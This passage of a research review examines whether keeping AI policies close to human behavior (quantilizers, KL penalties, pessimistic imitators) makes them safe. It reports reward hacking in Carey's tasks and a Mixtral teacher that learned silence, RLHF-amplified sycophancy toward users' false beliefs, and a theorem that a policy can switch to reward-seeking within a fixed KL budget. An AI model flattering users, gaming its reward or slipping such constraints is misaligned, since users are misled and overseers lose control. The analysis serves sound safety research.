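| KL budget of 2 nats | 61% | 10% |

Suppose a sequence takes ten messages, and a human would take each step 10% of the time, so the whole sequence has a one-in-ten-billion chance. A closeness limit of 2 nats per message lets the AI take each step about 95% of the time and complete the sequence 61% of the time. A limit of 2 nats for the whole conversation still lets it complete the sequence one time in ten.

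MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Limiting whole plans keeps the cap from multiplying with each step, but it leaves a much weaker optimizer. For example, a ten-message conversation can stay within a tenfold cap if each message has a cap of 1.26, since ten factors of 1.26 multiply to about ten. The quantilizer would discard only the worst 21% of candidate messages at each step, which would filter out clumsy answers but could hardly find brilliant ones.

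It is also hard to say where a plan ends. A user may return every day, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can continue what it started. If each conversation has a tenfold cap, a plan spread over thirty of them can become up to 10^30 times as likely as it was under the human distribution. Repeated training on the better-scoring of two answers has the same effect, because each round can double an answer's probability. After five rounds the one-in-1,000 manipulation can reach 3.2%, and after ten rounds 64%. For the bound to hold, a developer has to measure it from the original human distribution, not from the previous version of the model.

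### Carey's experiments

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers against specification gaming, also called reward hacking, on three simulated tasks. Carey gave the agents a flawed reward in each task and separately measured how well they did what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted | How a maximizing agent gamed it |
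|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Keep moving forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Each quantilizer learned by imitating only the fraction $q$ of human attempts that scored highest on the flawed reward, with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed reward.

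In all three tasks, the maximizing agent scored well on the flawed reward but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers did better than it. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but quantilizers with larger values of $q$ hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximizing agent but only partly true of the imitator.

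The small amount of data may explain some of this. One percent of 380 pinball games is only about four games, while one percent of the Hopper attempts is 38. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximate a true quantilizer, so the theoretical guarantee does not strictly cover them. The results are decent evidence that staying close to human demonstrations prevents crude gaming, but weaker evidence that choosing the best-scoring demonstrations adds much to copying all of them. No task had a human judge whom the agent could mislead.

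Carey's theoretical results show when the guarantee fails. If human behavior loses at most $k$ on average through effects that the measured reward misses, and those effects are never positive, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$. But human behavior may also have large unmeasured benefits that offset its unmeasured harms. Suppose one action in 1,000 does 1,000 units of unmeasured harm and another does 1,000 units of unmeasured good, so that people break even on average. A 0.1-quantilizer could make the harmful action ten times as common and drop the beneficial one, for an average loss of ten units. Carey shows that when neither the unmeasured harms nor the unmeasured benefits have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. MIRI's announcement mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

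### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a restricted output. Someone could build roughly a 1/16-quantilizer by generating 16 human-like actions and letting a maximizer choose one. The maximizer contributes only a number from 1 to 16, which is four bits of information. For a 0.001-quantilizer, it would contribute about ten bits. According to this objection, researchers who doubt that restricting an AI's output makes it safe should also doubt quantilizers.

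A four-bit closeness limit is roughly equivalent to letting a maximizer choose four bits, but this doesn't undermine the guarantee, because the small number of bits is another way of stating the cap. What four bits can do depends on the options they select from. A maximizer that can send any four bits to a computer might conceivably do something strange with them, but one that picks from 16 things a person might have said can only produce one of those 16. Reliably singling out an act that people perform once in a billion cases takes about 30 bits.

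Adam Jermyn makes a different objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), a post about building quantilizers from models trained on human text. A model that samples once is about as capable as a random competent person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in human behavior. Taking more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. In Jermyn's view, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also needs many samples, about 1,000 for ten bits of selection. *Embedded Agency* warns that, in practice, a developer can keep reducing $q$ and see better performance each time until the system suddenly fails.

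This objection is strongest when the useful act and the harmful act are about equally rare. If an excellent answer and a manipulative one each occur once in 1,000 cases, only the evaluator can favor one over the other, whatever the setting of $q$. The limit works much better when the harmful act is far rarer. Suppose people give an excellent answer once in 100 cases and do something catastrophic once in a billion. If the evaluator ranks excellent answers highest, best-of-100 produces one 63% of the time. Even if the evaluator ranks the catastrophic act highest, best-of-100 produces it at most once in ten million cases.

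Replying to Jermyn, one commenter argued that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not to make models of human behavior safer, and thought that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the safety lost from filtering. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden harm of actions, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem needs a limit only on the average hidden harm of human behavior, so a very harmful act is tolerable if people almost never do it. The cap on how often an act occurs holds regardless of how harmful the act is.

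However, a tiny human base rate is hard to confirm. If observers watch $n$ human cases and never see the act, they can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that people do something less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million observations. A developer using a model of people also has to trust its estimates for rare acts. As *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out, an act that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any finite KL limit, but a model of humans may give some probability to acts no human would take, especially in novel situations.

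If the rate is one in a billion, best-of-64 raises it to at most about one in 16 million, so the act would probably never happen in a million separate conversations. A policy that used its full 2-nat KL allowance on the same act could commit it in about 110,000 of them (11%). The per-act cap therefore gives real protection against elaborate fraud or sabotage that people almost never commit, as long as it covers the whole plan and not just each step.

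The cap gives almost no protection against common behavior. If people agree with a false belief 10% of the time, a tenfold cap lets a system agree every time. Whether it does depends on how the evaluator scores agreement relative to the alternatives. A theorem about the covariance between approval and flattery makes this dependence precise.

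## Why selecting for approval raises flattery among human-like answers

People often praise a friend's dull short story, agree with a relative to keep the peace, or leave out facts that hurt their side of an argument. These examples contradict the safety argument's second premise, that human acts are not themselves manipulative. Because such acts are so common among people, limits that keep an AI's actions close to human ones do little to restrain them.

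Much of this behavior is ordinary politeness. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the value people get from their self-image. A speaker can preserve someone's face by affirming that self-image or avoiding challenges to it. The benchmark counts an answer as socially sycophantic if it does either to excess.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used an AI judge to score the human answers that come with this benchmark. Across about 3,000 requests for advice, 19% of the human answers validated the asker's feelings, 19% avoided direct guidance, and 63% accepted the asker's framing. Many of these answers were probably appropriate, since some people deserve sympathy and some framings are correct. Three base models, which had learned only to predict text, validated feelings in 22%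 to 30% of their answers, or 37% to 47% when the many garbled answers were excluded. An evaluator choosing among a reference model's answers will therefore find plenty of agreeable ones.

### What a KL penalty does to a common behavior

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia worked out how optimization changes the frequency of such answers in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer has a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$:

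$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is still the penalty coefficient, although the paper uses the letter for its inverse. $Z$ is the average weight.

Now let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The new policy's rate of agreement is the reference average of $A$ times the weight, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the reference model's own rate leaves a covariance:

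$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since $Z$ is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones, and falls when their average weight is lower.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers agree with the false belief, agreement earns 1 point more than correction, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each agreeing answer has a weight of $e^2$, or 7.39, and each correction has a weight of 1. The average weight $Z$ is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8, or 2.28. Agreement rises to 0.2 × 7.39 / 2.28, which is about 65%. The divergence from the reference model is 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.2) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.8), or about 0.47 nats, which is less than a quarter of a 2-nat budget. Even a policy that always agreed could diverge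 by as little as 1.61 nats.

The table shows the result for other values of $\beta$, and for an evaluator with the opposite preference.

| $\beta$ | Agreement if it earns 1 point more than correction | KL divergence in that case | Agreement if correction earns 1 point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.02 nats | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 nats | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 nats | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 nats | 0.2% |

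With the same reference model and penalty, agreement can more than triple or almost disappear depending on what the evaluator prefers, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

The size of the change also depends on how common the behavior was initially. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and a 1-point advantage, agreement that starts at 20% gains 45 percentage points, but agreement that starts at 90% gains only 8.5. Shapira and colleagues express this through the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reference rate. This factor is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user, so a model that assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes has little sycophancy to amplify.

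When the penalty is strong, average rewards are enough to predict the direction of change. The change is then approximately the covariance between agreement and reward, divided by $\beta$. When the penalty is weak, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, and a few outliers can reverse the result. Suppose agreement always scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score. If 20% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to 36% when $\beta$ is 1 but falls to 0.1% when $\beta$ is 0.2, because the corrections that score 3 then make up nearly all answers. Conversely, if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well, weakening the penalty can increase flattery even though the evaluator prefers corrections on average.

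### The matching result for best-of-N

Best-of-N depends on an answer's rank instead of its exact score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of reference answers that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, a drawn answer wins when the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Since any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, best-of-N multiplies the answer's reference probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is again a covariance:

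$$P_N(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, even by a tiny margin, best-of-16 raises agreement from 20% to 97%. Under a KL penalty, the size of the margin matters. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a margin of 0.2 points would raise agreement only from 20% to 27%.

Flattery can also fall under light selection and then rise as selection gets stronger. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are polished flattery that the evaluator ranks at the top, 15% are clumsy flattery that it ranks at the bottom, and 80% are corrections. Best-of-2 lowers the share of flattery from 20% to 12%, because it discards most of the clumsy flattery. Best-of-16 raises it to 56%, because sixteen draws will more often than not include a polished one. A developer who tested only best-of-2 would conclude that the evaluator was reducing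 sycophancy.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

Reward models usually convert the difference between two answers' scores into a preference probability with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers $y$. The 1-point advantage for agreement in the example means that raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time. If they chose it 55% of the time, its advantage would be only 0.2 points, but that would still raise agreement from 20% to 93% if $\beta$ were 0.05.

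Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees and the other corrects. They prove that, with unlimited data and a model that fits the raters' preferences, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average across these pairs. If the model fits the preferences imperfectly, the raters' bias still carries over to the reward when the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

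Because the average reward is an average of log-odds, agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward slightly favors correction, because a 1% win rate is much further from even odds than a 60% win rate.

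Raters who like to see users supported may prefer answers that endorse a policy when the user likes it and condemn it when the user doesn't. This bias need not favor either side of a dispute, so collecting equal numbers of questions from each side would not remove it.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The paper conjectures this but does not test it. It matters for chatbots that learn from a thumbs up or down, since the person rating the answer is the one whose belief it supports or contradicts.

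Users seem to like being told they are right. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of returning for similar questions 13% higher. The experiment had no outside raters, so it cannot show whether users favor sycophantic responses more than other people would.

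### Testing whether the reward's tilt predicts behavior

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken view. In one type, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure." In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is certain. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can.

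For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. That proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

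The researchers then divided the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. Selecting for approval can therefore make a model more honest, and it did so on most of these questions.

One weakness is that the 64 agreeing answers and the 64 corrections came from different instructions. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, which the reward models may have been partly responding to. The researchers did not control for length or tone. The best-of-N test reduces this concern, because the second model answered without those instructions and its behavior still moved in the predicted direction. The researchers also compared a version of the second model before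 and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. That is only one pair of models, and the study's reward models were much smaller than many that companies use.

### Correcting the reward

If the reward favors agreement with falsehoods, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, among all those that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference model does. They prove that there is exactly one. Training produces it if the developer deducts a fixed amount from every answer that agrees with the false belief:

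$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ of the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the corrections. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, these are 7.39 and 1, so the deduction is 0.5 × ln 7.39, or 1 point. This cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings the rate of agreement back from 65% to 20%. If the reward already favors correction, the deduction is zero and training can reduce sycophancy as usual.

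This correction stops RLHF from making things worse, but it leaves the reference model's 20% in place. A developer who wanted less flattery would have to deduct more. Calculating a separate deduction for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a version with one deduction for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version guarantees only that average agreement across those prompts does not rise. The researchers did not train a model with either version. They note that in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

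Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Without the second, the deduction would also penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right. Users often imply their views through tone or what they leave out, so a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector can hack it, just as it can hack approval, by learning answers that flatter the user without triggering the detector.

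A detector can also penalize appropriate warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, found that the scorers in *ELEPHANT* count warmth toward sycophancy. Replies that researchers designed to get the lowest possible scores passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. Penalizing a model based on such scores could train it to be cold to people who need comfort.

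### Earlier evidence from trained models

Researchers had measured sycophancy in trained models before this theory existed. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested language models with short biographies in which a user stated an opinion and then asked a question about it. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the biography, even when they had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers thought this was understandable because people often talk online with others who share their views.

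The following year, Sharma and colleagues tested five commercial assistants on more natural tasks. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to have written it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Their results for Claude 2 fit the covariance account. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's preferences and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When best-of-N used the same reward model to choose among an earlier Claude model's answers, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. The covariance depends on the available answers as well as the reward, so a reward model can reduce sycophancy in one set of answers and increase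 it in another. The experiment did not measure the covariance, so other differences between the two procedures could also explain the result.

Another of their tests shows how much the result depends on the evaluator. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and let a reward model choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal evaluator that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

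### How chatbots compare with people

More recent studies compare chatbots directly with people. When people answered the advice questions that Cheng and colleagues used, 39% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The 11 language models did so 48% more on average. The researchers present this as a difference from the human rate, so it is probably in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it is a relative increase, the models' rate was about 58%.

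Neither increase would move a model far from human behavior as measured by KL divergence, the usual measure. If nothing else about the answers changed, going from 39% to 87% would require a divergence of about 0.5 nats, and going from 39% to 58% would require only 0.07. A limit of 2 nats would allow either.

The models were agreeable even when the user described doing something wrong. The researchers gave them 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a position. The technology news site The Decoder describes a milder case from the study, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o told the user, "Your intention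 to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

Newer models have the same tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the main consumer chatbots in September 2026. An AI judge counted the considerations for and against the user's position in each model's first response. On average, every model gave more considerations for than against, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. The test did not compare the models with people, so it does not show how much of this tendency goes beyond what a person would do.

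### Which stage of training adds the flattery

Comparing finished chatbots with people does not reveal which stage of training made the chatbots agreeable. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, using the copies their developers had released after each stage. The results challenge the common view that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy.

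After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On requests for advice, the share of answers that validated the asker's feelings changed as follows:

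| Source of the answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 22% | 80% | 76% |
| OLMo 3 | 26% | 84% | 90% |
| Tülu 3 | 30% | 65% | 61% |
| People, for comparison | 19% | | |

This fits the theorem better than it might seem to, because the theorem predicts an increase only where the reward favors agreement, and a small one where agreement is already very common. Preference training also had opposite effects on different behaviors in the same model. Yang and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of validating those writers from 74% to 88%, but lowered its rate of accepting their framing from 88% to 71%. When asked for a one-word verdict on the same posts, SmolLM3 sided with the writer 82% of the time before preference training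 and 54% afterwards, though after training it also failed more often to give a clear verdict.

The preference data somewhat favored sycophancy. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in each model associated with agreeing with the user, and used it to score the training examples. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. But the fine-tuning data had similar scores overall, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

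The fine-tuning result is more troubling for the human-likeness constraint, because developers usually use the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty. In these three families, that model validated people's feelings more than three times as often as the human advice-givers did, so a KL penalty would have helped preserve the excess. AI systems that had already been through preference training also wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples. Some of the flattery that the three models learned by imitation may have first developed in those systems because it won approval. Yang and colleagues could not check this, because the companies that built those systems have not published their training recipes.

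## When the reference is a model of humans rather than a human

A fine-tuned model that flatters more than people do is a poor stand-in for them. A better imitator would make the safety argument's third premise, that the reference really is human behavior, almost true. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, presented at a conference in 2025, that this is not enough, because even an ideal imitator leaves a reward-seeking policy room to behave in ways that no person would.

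### Close to the model but far from the person

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Training an imitator on human behavior makes the human's divergence from the model small. That divergence is an average over what people do, so it barely rises if the model also gives a little probability to things people never do. A KL penalty then keeps the policy's divergence from the model small, but neither step limits the policy's divergence from the human.

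The paper proves this with a two-action example. Suppose a person never threatens a user, and a model of that person does so 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by this measure. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes threatens users and the person never does. A policy allowed to diverge from the model by up to 2 nats could threaten users about 58% of the time.

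### Why a careful predictor leaves room for strange behavior

Suppose an imitator has learned from millions of conversations, all from before 2030. One explanation of the data is that people answer in a certain way. Another is that they answer that way until 2030 and differently afterward. Both fit the data equally well. The second takes longer to describe, so a predictor that favors simple explanations will give it less weight, but there are no grounds for giving it zero weight.

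The main theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that might be generating the data. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight relative to the others, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

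Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. Every program that describes the human has a variant that behaves identically until $E$ and maximizes reward afterwards. The variant needs extra code to recognize $E$, calculate the reward and search for actions that earn it. If that code takes $\Delta$ bits, the variant starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data doesn't change that ratio. When $E$ occurs, the variants together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

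Write $\xi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the reward-seeking policy. For any sequence of actions $a$ after the event,

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a constant for the search code. The third term, which combines the target reward $v$ with the imitator's probability for the history so far, $\xi(h)$, tells the search when to stop. (The paper's statement of the theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

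If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the twins would hold at least a millionth of the weight, and the policy could switch to seeking reward while adding at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. This limit is the same however long the policy seeks reward. The policy can also match the imitator exactly until $E$ happens, which adds no divergence and leaves all of the permitted divergence for the switch.

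The real value of $\Delta$ is probably much larger. The researchers describe $d$ as small, but code that searches through plans is likely to take at least several hundred bits. With 500 bits, the limit is about 347 nats. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed number of nats can be enough for a permanent change, but not that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. Over a million tokens, 347 nats comes to about 0.0003 nats per token, which would look like nearly perfect imitation.

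More training data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex to describe, and the safe budget rises with that complexity. But the researchers prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Their proof uses the passing of time as the event. Some enormous numbers, such as a 1 followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future moment that can be described simply.

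That moment may be extremely far away, so this result is less worrying for a system that will run for only a few years. In practice, the risk depends on how often simple but unprecedented things happen while the system is in use. The researchers point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure might not help. The paper also considers total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the human.

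### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The researchers tested part of this argument on the base version of Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral AI. In a simulated conversation, one copy of Mixtral played a student and a trained policy played the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy's reward was the sum of these scores. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reference model for the teacher was also the base version of Mixtral.

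The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A weak penalty had no real effect once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised that budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran the 20-nat version three times and the 10-nat version four times, leaving out one 10-nat run that had learned to get much less reward than the others.

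With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 points, and empty replies take up very little of the transcript. If an empty exchange takes eight tokens, for instance, a conversation has room for about 30 of them, worth 15 points, whereas five ordinary replies could earn at most 5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Ten nats were too few for it to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of them to make silence more likely.

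Most of the penalty for diverging from the reference model came in the first few replies. Language models tend to continue patterns in a text, so after a few blank lines Mixtral itself predicted more of them. Suppose the reference model gives the first silence a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, and each later one 99%. The first two silences add 6.9 and 2.3 nats to the penalty, but the next twenty add only 0.2 nats in total. The theorem's policy likewise incurs one large penalty when it first changes its behavior.

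If a policy within 10 nats of the reference model always shows some pattern, the model must produce that pattern with a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,026. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They concluded that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, although it was within 10 nats of the model.

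This is a reasonable guess, but they did not check it against Mixtral's training data. Strictly, the figure also applies only to a pattern that appears every time, and the 10-nat teacher sometimes spoke. Blank replies may also be more common in web text than in real lessons, because the web contains worksheets and unfinished scripts in which nothing follows a speaker's name. In that case, Mixtral may have been imitating its data well, and the mismatch would be between web text and real teachers.

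#### Total and per-token divergence

The researchers then trained the same policies further on conversations twice as long without raising the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. If behavior depended on the average divergence per token, the longer conversations should have looked more normal instead.

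A teacher with a total divergence of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as one with 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the per-token average. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token answer.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result to adversarial images, where tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. The commenter suggested checking that a text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A summary of the silent lessons would look odd, even though most of their tokens were individually likely. The commenter offered this only as a suggestion and noted that someone would have to test whether strange behavior really produces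 improbable summaries.

#### What the teacher experiment can support

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat teacher | Reference model, 85% | Reference model, 71% |
| Reference model against 20-nat teacher | Reference model, 89% | Reference model, 96% |
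| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82% | 10-nat teacher, 86% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it is easy to notice that a teacher has stopped talking. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation. The policy exploited a crude reward that counted blank replies as half a success, and any human overseer reading the transcript would have objected. No person took part in the conversations or was deceived by them.

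The link to the theorem is also partial. Solomonoff induction cannot be run in full, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. In the theorem, the new behavior has a short description because it comes from a short program for maximizing reward. Silence is simple for a different reason, and the researchers say they did not verify this step. They did confirm that a policy can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior and then stay there with little penalty. A reference model fine-tuned on helpful answers might be harder to push into silence, though it could have other patterns that the policy could continue with just as little penalty.

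### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed fix is to change the reference model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely a person is to take any given action. It keeps a weighted list of possible descriptions of the person, as Solomonoff induction does, and selects the most plausible ones. A description is selected if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the descriptions ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected description gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

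Suppose three descriptions of how someone responds to a user's false belief are still plausible:

| | Correct the user | Agree with the user | Threaten the user | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 88% | 10% | 2% | |
| Description B | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Description C | 80% | 19% | 1% | |
| Ordinary imitator (equal weights) | 86% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

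The ordinary imitator averages the three descriptions, so it leaves a 1% chance of a threat, which a reward-seeking policy could increase. The pessimistic imitator rules out threats because one plausible description rules them out.

If the true description is anywhere in the group, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Lowering the reference probability of an action can only increase a policy's measured divergence, so

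$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ is the pessimistic imitator and $\tau$ is the person. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person too. If the person would never do something, the policy can't do it either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do."

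The guarantee depends on keeping the true description in the group. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that it stays there forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the description's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100 million for 99% confidence. The true description has to be on the list, and the designer must estimate its starting weight without knowing which description it is. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results.

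A small $\alpha$ lets more descriptions into the group, so they differ more and the imitator asks for help more often. The researchers proved that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But with two possible actions and the numbers above, their upper limit on that sum is about $5 \times 10^{31}$, which is too large to guarantee anything on a human timescale. Observing the person first could raise the true description's weight and lower the limit.

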